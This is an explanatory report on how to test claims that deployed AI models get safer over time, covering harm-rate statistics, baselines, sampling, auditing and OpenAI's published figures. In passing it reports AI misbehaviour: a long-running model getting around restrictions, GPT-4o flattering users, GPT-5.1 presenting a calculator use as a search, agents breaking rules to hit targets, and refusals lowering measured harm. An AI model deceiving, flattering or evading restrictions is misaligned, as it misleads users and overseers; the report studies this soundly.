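# Verifying claims that deployed AI models become safer over time

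## What is claimed, and what changes while a model is in use

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep changing them after release. They watch how people use the product, look for harmful outputs, retrain the model or add safeguards around it, and release the result. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argues that this cycle makes AI safer, and sometimes gives figures. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80 percent drop in undesired responses.

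Few settled methods exist for testing such a statement. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, found agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but described the methods and even the vocabulary as "nascent and scattered". OpenAI plans to publish more figures in a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

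### The argument for releasing and correcting

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning behind iterative deployment, the company's practice of learning from each system in real use to prepare for the next. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive in one jump. On that view, the only sensible practice was to treat current systems with more caution than their power warranted, so OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. OpenAI argues that if the next system resembles the current one, watching the current one in use is the best way to prepare, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

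OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full turn of the cycle. The company had trained a model to work unattended for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. The model kept trying where earlier models had given up, and it got around restrictions in ways that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause a session. OpenAI then tested the model again in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and resumed limited access.

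The episode is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the product became safer overall, because OpenAI chose to replay situations with known failures, and a fix usually works best on the cases that prompted it.

### Why the next version can be worse

The argument depends on continuity between versions, but OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Each new version involves new training, which can introduce one fault while removing another.

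In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well on the company's standard tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it four days after the rollout started. One suspected cause is that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Feedback from deployment therefore probably helped to make the model worse, which is a problem for the case for iterative deployment.

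OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of deception, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. In pre-release tests on coding work, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, meaning it more often acted against what people intended.

A new version can also do things that no earlier version could. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A clean record from models that lacked this ability is almost no evidence of how often Astra's safeguards will fail.

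Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the argument on different grounds. He thought it inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has since moved some way towards requiring evidence beforehand. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

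Comparisons across versions do not show whether newer models are generally safer. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 workplace scenarios, each of which gave the model an incentive to break rules to meet a target. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent for Grok and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent for GPT.

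Whether newer models are safer depends on the harm in question. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that violations fell steadily with release date for GPT and Claude models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 8 and 10 percent more often on newer releases from the same two families. For GPT, the whole rise came from prompts that combine text with images, while text-only attacks succeeded slightly less often on the newer models.

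A line of models can also become less safe before it becomes safer. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks drew harmful content from Google's Gemma 2 in 19.0 percent of attempts, from Gemma 3 in 33.7 percent and from Gemma 4 in 12.3 percent, though with only three runs per model. Someone who compared only Gemma 2 with Gemma 4 would report an improvement and miss that Gemma 3 was worse. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same problem in AI-written code, where comparing the first and newest versions from three Chinese developers hides a decline in security between them. An update can also raise the average score while the new model fails individual questions that the old one got right, as shown in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety.

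### Three claims that share one phrase

People use "safer over time" for three different claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

One claim is that a newer version of the model is safer than an older one. To test this claim, an analyst gives both versions the same requests, as Li and colleagues did, so that only the model differs.

Another claim is that the whole deployed system has become safer. This system includes the model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), filters, routing, tools and account enforcement. The other parts can improve while the model stays the same. When OpenAI retrained its default model in 2025, it also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and widened access to crisis hotlines. It later added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT to help it recognise risks that become clear only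 over time. Such measures can protect ChatGPT's users without helping a customer who builds another product on the same model.

The remaining claim is that people have better grounds for calling an unchanged model safe, because evidence has accumulated. Li and colleagues saw no misconduct by Claude Opus 4.7 in 80 runs, two for each of 40 scenarios. Their 95 percent upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it would fail is nevertheless 8.81 percent. If the true share were that high, 40 scenarios in a row would still show no misconduct 2.5 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.0881)^40 ≈ 0.025. With 400 scenarios without misconduct, the bound for the same model would drop to about 0.9 percent. OpenAI made this kind of claim about its long-running model when it reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. It did not give the number of sessions,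 so outsiders cannot calculate a bound.

### Four things that can move a reported harm rate

Most claims about safety over time are about a harm rate, which is the number of harmful outputs or events of a defined kind per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as messages, conversations or active users. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in a set of recent conversations, labelled the new replies automatically, and estimated how often unwanted behaviour would occur.

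The reported rate depends heavily on the measure of exposure, such as users or messages. OpenAI estimated that, in the same traffic, 0.07 percent of weekly users but only 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company that reported the share of users one year and the share of messages the next would appear to have cut the problem by six sevenths, even if nothing had changed.

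Even if the definition stays fixed, a harm rate can change for four reasons, and only some of them involve a better model.

The system around a model can change while the model stays the same. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday to curb the model's flattery, and began restoring the older model on Monday. A daily chart of flattery could therefore have shown an improvement before OpenAI replaced the model.

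Users and their requests can change. OpenAI noted in the same account that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. More of these conversations create more chances for certain harms, even if the model handles each one as well as before. Developers' decisions also change the user mix (the shares of different kinds of users and requests). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced that people the system takes to be under 18 are automatically placed in a separate version, which removes them from the main version's traffic.

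The attackers can change. Stein and Dunlop (2024) pointed out in *Safe beyond sale* that some providers scan conversations for state-backed hackers and close their accounts. The harm rate may then fall until the hackers come back under other names. An update can also lower the harm rate temporarily. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another, so a new model may look robust while attackers are still trying their old prompts.

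Finally, the safety test itself can change. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI said that it would soon stop publishing results on an older test set and instead report results on a harder one, where it expected lower scores. A reader who treated the two sets of results as one series would see a decline in safety that never happened. The rules for counting harmful answers matter just as much. The Gemma study found that counting every answer other than a refusal as a successful attack overstated harmful answers two- to threefold in its main test, and six- to sixteenfold when it tried attacks developed for one model on another.

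Several things can change at once on the day a model is released. The model is new, users adapt to what it can do, old attacks stop working, and the developer may also introduce a new test.

### Updates in steps and models that learn in use

Today's main chatbots do not learn from the people who talk to them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), test it and then release it. They may use conversations to develop a later version, but they test that version separately. A test result therefore describes the model in use until the next update.

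Under continual learning, a model's weights change during use. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from every suggestion a programmer accepts or rejects. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Afterwards, some users object to its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns that complying satisfies users. After six months it refuses less often than the version testers examined, although nobody attacked it or decided on the change. The Initiative does not count memory or document retrieval as this kind of learning, because they leave the weights unchanged and a developer can delete a harmful document. They still alter the deployed system, however, and OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse.

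The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) covers intermediate forms, in which agents fine-tune themselves, load small add-on sets of weights or revise their own prompts. It warns that an update meant for one task may change what the agent refuses in others.

Which statistics make sense depends on whether a model is updated in steps or learns continuously. If it is updated in steps and the developer discloses the dates, an analyst can compare the weeks before and after each update. A model that learns continuously has no separate old and new versions to compare, and a clean record from January becomes weaker evidence as the year goes on.

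### Chance, false alarms and power

Suppose a system produces 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, and reviewers label a random sample of 50,000 conversations. They will find 50 harmful outputs on average, but the count will vary by chance from sample to sample, which is called sampling error. About 95 percent of samples will contain between 36 and 64, so a fall from 58 one month to 43 the next may be only sampling error. Li and colleagues saw misconduct by Gemini Pro drop from 55.6 to 43.8 percent between versions, but with about 80 runs per version, even that gap was within the range of chance.

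A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement the analyst tries to rule out, which is usually that nothing has changed. The analyst calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and rejects the null hypothesis if that probability is small, by convention below 5 percent.

A test for change can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm reports a change that didn't happen, which gives a developer credit for progress that wasn't made or leads a team watching for deterioration to investigate needlessly. A missed change is a real change that the test fails to detect. Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, so a test with 80 percent power misses a change of that size one time in five.

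The table shows the chance of detecting a real drop from 10 to 7 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations. The figures apply when the analyst knows the old rate exactly, reviewers make no mistakes, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

| Conversations reviewed | Expected count at the old rate | Expected count at the new rate | Count that justifies reporting a fall | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
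| 10,000 | 10 | 7 | 4 or fewer | 17% |
| 50,000 | 50 | 35 | 38 or fewer | 73% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 70 | 83 or fewer | 94% |

With 10,000 conversations, the analyst would miss a real improvement of 30 percent about five times in six. A finding of "no significant change" in a sample of that size is therefore poor evidence that the rate held steady. If the old rate is also estimated from a sample of equal size, the chance of detecting the improvement with 50,000 conversations falls to roughly one half.

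A sample's usefulness depends on how many harmful outputs reviewers can expect to find in it, and for rare harms even very large samples contain too few. OpenAI does not expect its simulations of deployment to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

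## Stating the claim so that data can refute it

Data can refute a claim only if someone has settled beforehand which results would count against it. "Our chatbot became safer this year" leaves open, among other things, which harms count and which periods to compare. If harmful answers about self-harm became more common, the company can point to a fall in harmful answers about weapons. If the harm rate is higher than last spring's, it can use last winter's instead. Each choice may be reasonable, but a company that chooses after looking at the data can nearly always find a comparison that shows improvement.

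A version that data could refute might read: "In English-language conversations with adults, our chatbot gave usable instructions for self-harm at least 20 percent less often per 10,000 conversations from April to June this year than from April to June last year, and its refusal rate for harmless health questions rose by no more than one percentage point."

### Choices to make before seeing the data

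The analyst needs a written definition of the harm, and should count severe cases separately from mild ones. Suppose a system produced 90 mildly harmful answers and 10 severe ones in one quarter, then 50 mild and 20 severe ones in the next, with the same amount of use in both quarters. The total fell by 30 percent, but the number of severe answers doubled.

The exposure unit should match how the harm occurs. Some harms build up over a whole conversation, as when a model gradually confirms a user's delusion, and for those the natural unit is the conversation. If the rate of such harm stays at 100 per 100,000 conversations while the average conversation grows from 10 messages to 20, the rate per message halves.

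The plan should also name the users, languages and products it covers. Suppose 90 percent of conversations are in English, and the harm rate falls from 10 to 7 per 10,000 in English but doubles from 10 to 20 in all other languages. The overall rate still falls by 17 percent. Whether the model became "safer" depends on whether the claim was about everyone on average or about each group.

Each extra harm category is another chance to find an improvement by luck. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives before-and-after scores for 13 categories of disallowed content. Suppose an analyst tests 13 unrelated categories for improvement, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive in each. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one apparent improvement is 1 − 0.95^13, or 49 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent equally among the categories,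 which leaves about 0.4 percent for each.

A company that claims improvement in all 13 harms needs no correction for multiple tests, because every test has to succeed. But if each test has 80 percent power, all 13 will succeed only about 5 percent of the time, even if all 13 harms really fell. A workable plan is to name one or two main harms that must fall and set a limit on how far any of the others may rise.

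Finally, a model can produce less harm by refusing more requests. Suppose reviewers find 100 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations about medicines. The next version refuses 30 percent of these conversations at random, and reviewers find 70 harmful answers. The harm rate across all conversations has fallen by 30 percent, but the rate among those the model answers is still 1 in 1,000. The refusals also leave 30,000 people without help, most of whom asked harmless questions. The plan should therefore include a set of harmless requests close to the dangerous topic and a limit on how often the new version may refuse them.

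OpenAI's 13 scores measure whether a model avoided disallowed output, so a model that refused every request would get full marks. The addendum doesn't measure whether models refuse harmless requests.

### The improvement margin and the three verdicts

The improvement margin is the smallest reduction in the harm rate that counts as an improvement. Without a margin, a company could call a fall of half a percent an improvement if it had enough data to distinguish that fall from chance.

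Write r for the later harm rate divided by the baseline, and m for the margin. With a margin of 20 percent, m is 0.2. The analyst then tests two hypotheses:

- Not improved by the margin: r is greater than 1 − m.
- Improved by the margin: r is 1 − m or less.

The data support the claim if they reject the hypothesis that safety did not improve by the margin, and refute it if they reject the hypothesis that it did. If they reject neither hypothesis, the claim is unresolved.

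The analyst can run both tests by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for r, a range that would contain the true value in 90 percent of many repetitions. With a 20 percent margin, an interval wholly below 0.80 supports the claim, one wholly above 0.80 refutes it, and one that contains 0.80 leaves it unresolved. The interval falls entirely below the true value about 5 percent of the time and entirely above it about 5 percent of the time, so the risk of wrongly supporting a claim is at most about 5 percent, and so is the risk of wrongly refuting one.

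When both periods have the same exposure and the counts of harmful outputs are a in the first and b in the second, the interval runs approximately from (b/a) ÷ k to (b/a) × k, where k = exp(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b)). The table applies this to a system that starts at 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, again with a 20 percent margin.

| Conversations reviewed in each period | Harmful outputs before | Harmful outputs after | Later rate as a share of the baseline (90% interval) | Verdict |
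|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 35 | 70% (49–101%) | Unresolved |
| 500,000 | 500 | 350 | 70% (62–79%) | Supported |
| 500,000 | 500 | 415 | 83% (74–93%) | Unresolved |
| 500,000 | 500 | 480 | 96% (86–107%) | Refuted |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% (87–93%) | Refuted |

The first two rows have the same 30 percent fall, but only the larger sample can support the claim. In the third row the rate almost certainly fell, and the improvement would be significant in an ordinary test against "no change", but it is unclear whether the rate fell by as much as 20 percent. In the last row the rate certainly fell, but only by about 10 percent, which refutes the company's claim of at least 20 percent. "Refuted" therefore does not mean that the system became more dangerous. Showing that would require an interval wholly above 100 percent.

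A larger margin usually takes more conversations to test. Suppose the harm rate has fallen by 30 percent from 10 per 10,000. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that it fell at all, reviewers need about 120,000 conversations from each period. To have the same chance of showing that it fell by at least 20 percent, they need about 840,000. If the rate has halved, 84,000 are enough to show a fall of at least 20 percent. A company that expects only a modest improvement may therefore be tempted to choose a small margin, so the margin needs a reason from outside the data. For example, it could be the smallest reduction that would change a decision, such as whether to offer the product to teenagers or to remove a safeguard that annoys users.

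The intervals in the table also assume that the analyst checks the data once, on a date fixed in advance. Someone who checks every week and stops at the first good result needs methods designed for repeated checks, such as e-values.

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for the same practice in medicine. They want hospitals to decide in advance how large a drop in performance they will tolerate, then test whether the actual drop exceeds it. According to a review they cite, only 9 percent of AI tools registered with the US regulator have a plan for monitoring after release. Their proposal covers models that predict, for instance, a diagnosis, but not language models.

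Their method tests for deterioration and has only two outcomes. If the data do not show an excessive drop, the hospital accepts that performance has held up. Suppose a model's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, the tolerable drop is 5 percentage points, and doctors have checked 100 cases from each period. The test will miss this drop about three times in four. Under the three-verdict rule, most of those misses would become "unresolved", and the hospital would know to check more cases.

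Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed standard instead of a baseline. A claim of improvement often needs this test too, because a harm rate can fall by 20 percent and still be far too high.

### How a baseline taken at a peak misleads

Suppose reviewers check the same number of conversations each month and find 50 harmful outputs on average, and nothing about the system or its users changes. Through sampling error alone, the worst month of a year will still have about 62 on average. If a company uses that month as its baseline, the likely return to 50 will look like a 19 percent improvement. In nearly half of such cases, the next month's count will be at least 20 percent below the peak, which meets the margin used above if the company quotes only those two counts.

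Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. The false improvement grows with the number of months from which someone picks the worst, averaging about 11 percent with three months and 22 percent with twenty-four.

This can happen without cheating. Companies tend to act when a problem is at its worst, after a bad month or a news story. They then compare the months after the fix with the month that prompted it, even though some of the fall would have happened without the fix.

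Large counts reduce the part of this error that comes from sampling. With 5,000 harmful outputs a month, sampling alone would make the worst of twelve months exceed the average by only about 2 percent. But real traffic also changes, for example when a new attack becomes popular or a distressing event is in the news, and these changes can produce high peaks in samples of any size.

The remedy is to choose the baseline period by a rule that does not depend on the results. For a claim about one update, a sensible baseline is the whole time the previous version was in use. For a claim about a year's progress, the same months of the previous year will do, since they also allow for seasonal changes such as school holidays. But a long baseline may average over several versions of the system, so the analyst should list them.

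### OpenAI's October 2025 claim

OpenAI reported that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80 percent, which is one of the more detailed claims of this kind. The company retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians and released it on 3 October 2025. OpenAI published three comparisons for conversations that may involve psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

| Measure | Older model | Reported result | Fall in undesired answers |
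|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5, version of 15 August 2025 | 65% fewer undesired answers | 65% |
| More than 1,000 hard test conversations, graded automatically | GPT-5, version of 15 August 2025 | Compliance up from 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 answers | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired answers | 39% |

All three comparisons show a change in the same direction, which is some evidence that the direction is right. But they used different conversations and graders, and the last also used a different older model, so none of them confirms the size of the change in the others.

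OpenAI gave the least detail about the figure from real conversations, which is the closest to what users experienced. It published the percentage fall without the two underlying rates, the number of conversations or an uncertainty interval. A 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 20 undesired answers in 100 to 7, or from 2 in 1,000 to 0.7. This figure, for psychosis and mania, describes a model update. OpenAI also reported a 65 percent fall for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it credited new safeguards as well as the new model, so that figure describes the deployed system.

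The hard test set gives the largest fall, from 73 failures in 100 to 8. According to OpenAI's addendum, the company built its new test sets around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it biases a comparison towards the new model. If two equally safe models each mishandled 10 percent of conversations, independently of each other, the older model would score zero on a test set made only of its own failures, and the newer one would score 90 percent. A test set made only of the newer model's failures would reverse the scores.

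The August version passed 27 percent of OpenAI's set, so the set is less lopsided than that. Still, the addendum's scores on older self-harm test sets allow a rough check. On those sets, failures fell by 47 percent for users expressing an intent to harm themselves and by 44 percent for requests for self-harm instructions. They fell by 90 percent on the new mental health set and by 95 percent on the new emotional reliance set. Some of the difference probably comes from training that concentrated on the new categories, and some from the way OpenAI chose the cases.

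The test score also has two descriptions. OpenAI's announcement describes it as the share of answers that comply with desired behaviour. The addendum describes what is evidently the same score, which rises from 0.273 to 0.926, as the share that avoid disallowed content. An answer can avoid disallowed content and still be cold or useless to someone in distress.

The clinicians' ratings depend least on OpenAI's own graders, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish clinicians' ratings of the August version, so it is hard to rule out that the August baseline was taken when undesired answers were at a peak. For example, if GPT-4o gave 10 undesired answers per 100, the August version 17.4 and the October version 6.1, the October version would give 39 percent fewer than GPT-4o and 65 percent fewer than the August version. A good part of the 65 percent would then come from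 reversing a recent decline. Nothing OpenAI published shows that this happened, and the two percentages come from different conversations, so they may differ for other reasons. Comparing all three models on the same conversations would have shown whether the August version was worse than GPT-4o.

Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a good answer. They agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. If half of the answers were undesired, two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, which would put the clinicians about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

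The precision of the 39 percent figure depends on the share of GPT-4o's answers that clinicians judged undesired, which OpenAI did not give. If clinicians rated equal numbers of answers from each model and judged half of GPT-4o's undesired, the 90 percent interval for the reduction would run from about 28 to 48 percent, enough to support a claim of at least 20 percent. If they instead judged only a tenth undesired, the interval would run from about 5 to 61 percent, and the claim would be unresolved.

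With a 20 percent margin, the hard test set clearly supports the claim of improvement on the kind of conversation it contains. The claim about real conversations may well be true, since a 65 percent fall far exceeds the margin, but outsiders cannot judge it without the counts.

OpenAI's addendum also reports results that got worse. The share of acceptable answers on extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent, and the rate of invented answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49 to 52 percent. The extremism result could easily be due to chance. If that test set held 1,000 prompts, differences of this size would be common between two equally safe models.

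Repeating the measurement a year later may not reveal a trend. OpenAI warns that because its definitions and tools evolve, "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". The company could make them comparable by keeping the 2025 conversations and regrading them whenever its definitions change.

### Counts without a baseline

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. In support, it linked to news reports of two cases, in Brazil and Florida. Nobody can calculate any improvement from this figure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no number of users or conversations, and no count of arrests or charges.

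Even with an earlier quarter for comparison, the count would be hard to interpret. Referrals depend on how many people use ChatGPT, how many of them threaten violence, how many of those threats OpenAI detects and how serious a threat has to be before staff report it. If referrals rose to 300, the cause could be more users, more of them making threats, better detection or a lower threshold, and only better detection would clearly be progress. A fall to 100 would be just as ambiguous. The same goes for the 126,597 reports of child exploitation that OpenAI sent to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Both numbers are useful measures of OpenAI's activity, but neither measures the rate of harm.

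The planned Community Safety Report could supply what is missing. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and a new one will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" on violence prevention and on how well its safeguards work, but, as Rijo notes, it has not listed the measures it will publish.

The first edition will also be an awkward baseline. In the same October post, OpenAI announced new safeguards that would start reaching users within weeks. For example, ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and could end a conversation with someone fixated on hurting another person. A single figure for the half-year would therefore mix about four months under the old rules with up to two months under the new ones. Monthly rates, with the number of conversations behind each, would let readers compare the two periods.

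### Who does the measuring

A well-stated claim is still weak if the company that benefits from it can change the plan, pick the sample or leave out bad results. Medical researchers limit changes to the plan by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated copy in a public register before the data exist. For an AI system, the plan would include all the choices above and the analysis code. OpenAI has done something similar on a small scale by recording forecasts of a model's behaviour before its release.

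Some details of a plan might help attackers, such as the exact requests that graders look for. A company can keep these details private and publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string of characters computed from the document that nobody can turn back into the original text. When the company later releases the plan, even to a single auditor, the reader can recompute the hash, which will differ if any word has changed.

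Registration does not stop a company from supplying convenient data. It is safer for an outsider to draw the sample at random from the complete list of conversations, including those from accounts the company has closed. Suppose a million conversations contain 1,000 harmful outputs, 300 of them in accounts the company later bans. If the company starts deleting the records of banned accounts, a random sample of what remains will show a harm rate up to 30 percent lower, even though users experienced the same harm. The outsider should therefore count the missing records and ask why they are missing.

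Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

Someone also has to keep the old conversations. If a company deletes them, nobody can check the baseline later or apply a new definition of harm to it. But keeping them risks users' privacy, especially when people discuss their health. Experts at the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report asked how to monitor a system without intruding on its users. One compromise is to keep only a random sample, remove names and other identifying details, and let graders read it only on secure computers.

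The grader also has to stay the same, or the analyst must relabel the old sample with the new one. If the old grader caught 80 percent of harmful outputs and the new one catches 60, the change alone would lower the measured rate of harmful outputs by 25 percent. The company should also commit to publishing the results for every category in the plan, whatever they are. OpenAI's addendum comes close to this, and readers could not have known about the decline on extremism otherwise.

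Some of the necessary access now exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors in this position could also draw the sample and hold the registered plan for a claim of improvement, which is a narrower task than the one OpenAI has given them.

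### What standards, laws and pledges require

No official standard specifies how a company should do any of this. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers, sets no requirements. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. Another said recording uncertainty in monitoring results is extremely important and "in fact, ignored". The report lists as open questions who should monitor, what they should monitor and how often.

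Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The article does not require a baseline, a margin of improvement or proof that harm is falling, so a system whose harm rate never changes can satisfy it. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk, though a separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so the date for a particular system may be later.

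The most recent US commitments are in a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

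The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January as well. As of 6 December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

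The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean measuring how the models behave. An auditor who checks only the controls might find that a filter runs as designed and staff review every alert on time, even while the harm rate rises because users have found requests the filter does not recognise.

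Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection holds. An auditor who helped design a safeguard, or who agreed to leave the worst category of harm out of scope, could issue a favourable report without breaking the accord.

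## Measuring how often a deployed model does harm

An auditor measuring how a deployed model behaves starts with a log of perhaps billions of messages, nearly all of them harmless. The auditor draws a sample, has a grader (a person or another model) label each output as harmful or harmless, and calculates the rate of harmful outputs, adjusting for how the sample was drawn and for the grader's mistakes. An error at any of these steps can make the model seem to have improved when it hasn't, or hide a real improvement.

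Social media companies faced this problem earlier. Facebook (2019) measured how often people saw harmful content rather than how much of it existed, and compared this to measuring a pollutant's concentration in the air. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so the closest equivalent is the share of messages that are harmful.

### Choosing which conversations to read

Uniform random sampling gives every logged message the same chance of selection, so the harmful share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share of all logged traffic. Reviewers don't have to rely on a classifier to find the harm, but if there are 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages, they must read an average of 10,000 messages to find each one. Uniform sampling also misses conversations the developer does not store, and harm that builds up over weeks through messages that each look harmless.

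A cheaper method is to oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses this method on its content every day. A safety model gives each item a risk score, and items with high scores and many views are more likely to be selected. When calculating the rate, the analyst weights each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item 50 times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one gets one fiftieth of the weight. Every item needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind of harm that could never enter the sample.

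At Pinterest, oversampling raised the share of violating items in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. But a sample with more harmful items doesn't always give a more precise estimate. Suppose a classifier marks 1 percent of messages as risky, and these include 8 of every 10 harmful outputs. Suppose also that the true rate of harmful outputs is 10 per 100,000 messages, and that reviewers can label 100,000 messages.

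| Share of labels spent on risky messages | Harmful outputs found, on average | Equivalent number of uniformly sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform sampling) | 10 | 100,000 |
| 17% | 138 | 350,000 |
| 50% | 401 | 240,000 |
| 95% | 760 | 25,000 |

In the last row, reviewers find 76 times as much harm as under uniform sampling, but the estimate is much worse. They label only 5,000 ordinary messages, so the estimate changes greatly depending on whether those messages include a harm that the classifier missed. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very aggressive oversampling likewise made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate oversampling did.

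Reweighting also protects comparisons over time if the risk model gets worse. The sample then contains fewer harmful items, but the weights change to compensate. In the simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true value even when the quality of the risk scores declined severely, though the interval widened by 63 percent.

User reports cost almost nothing, but they depend on someone noticing a harm and objecting to it. People who ask for dangerous instructions and get them rarely complain. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured rate of violations.

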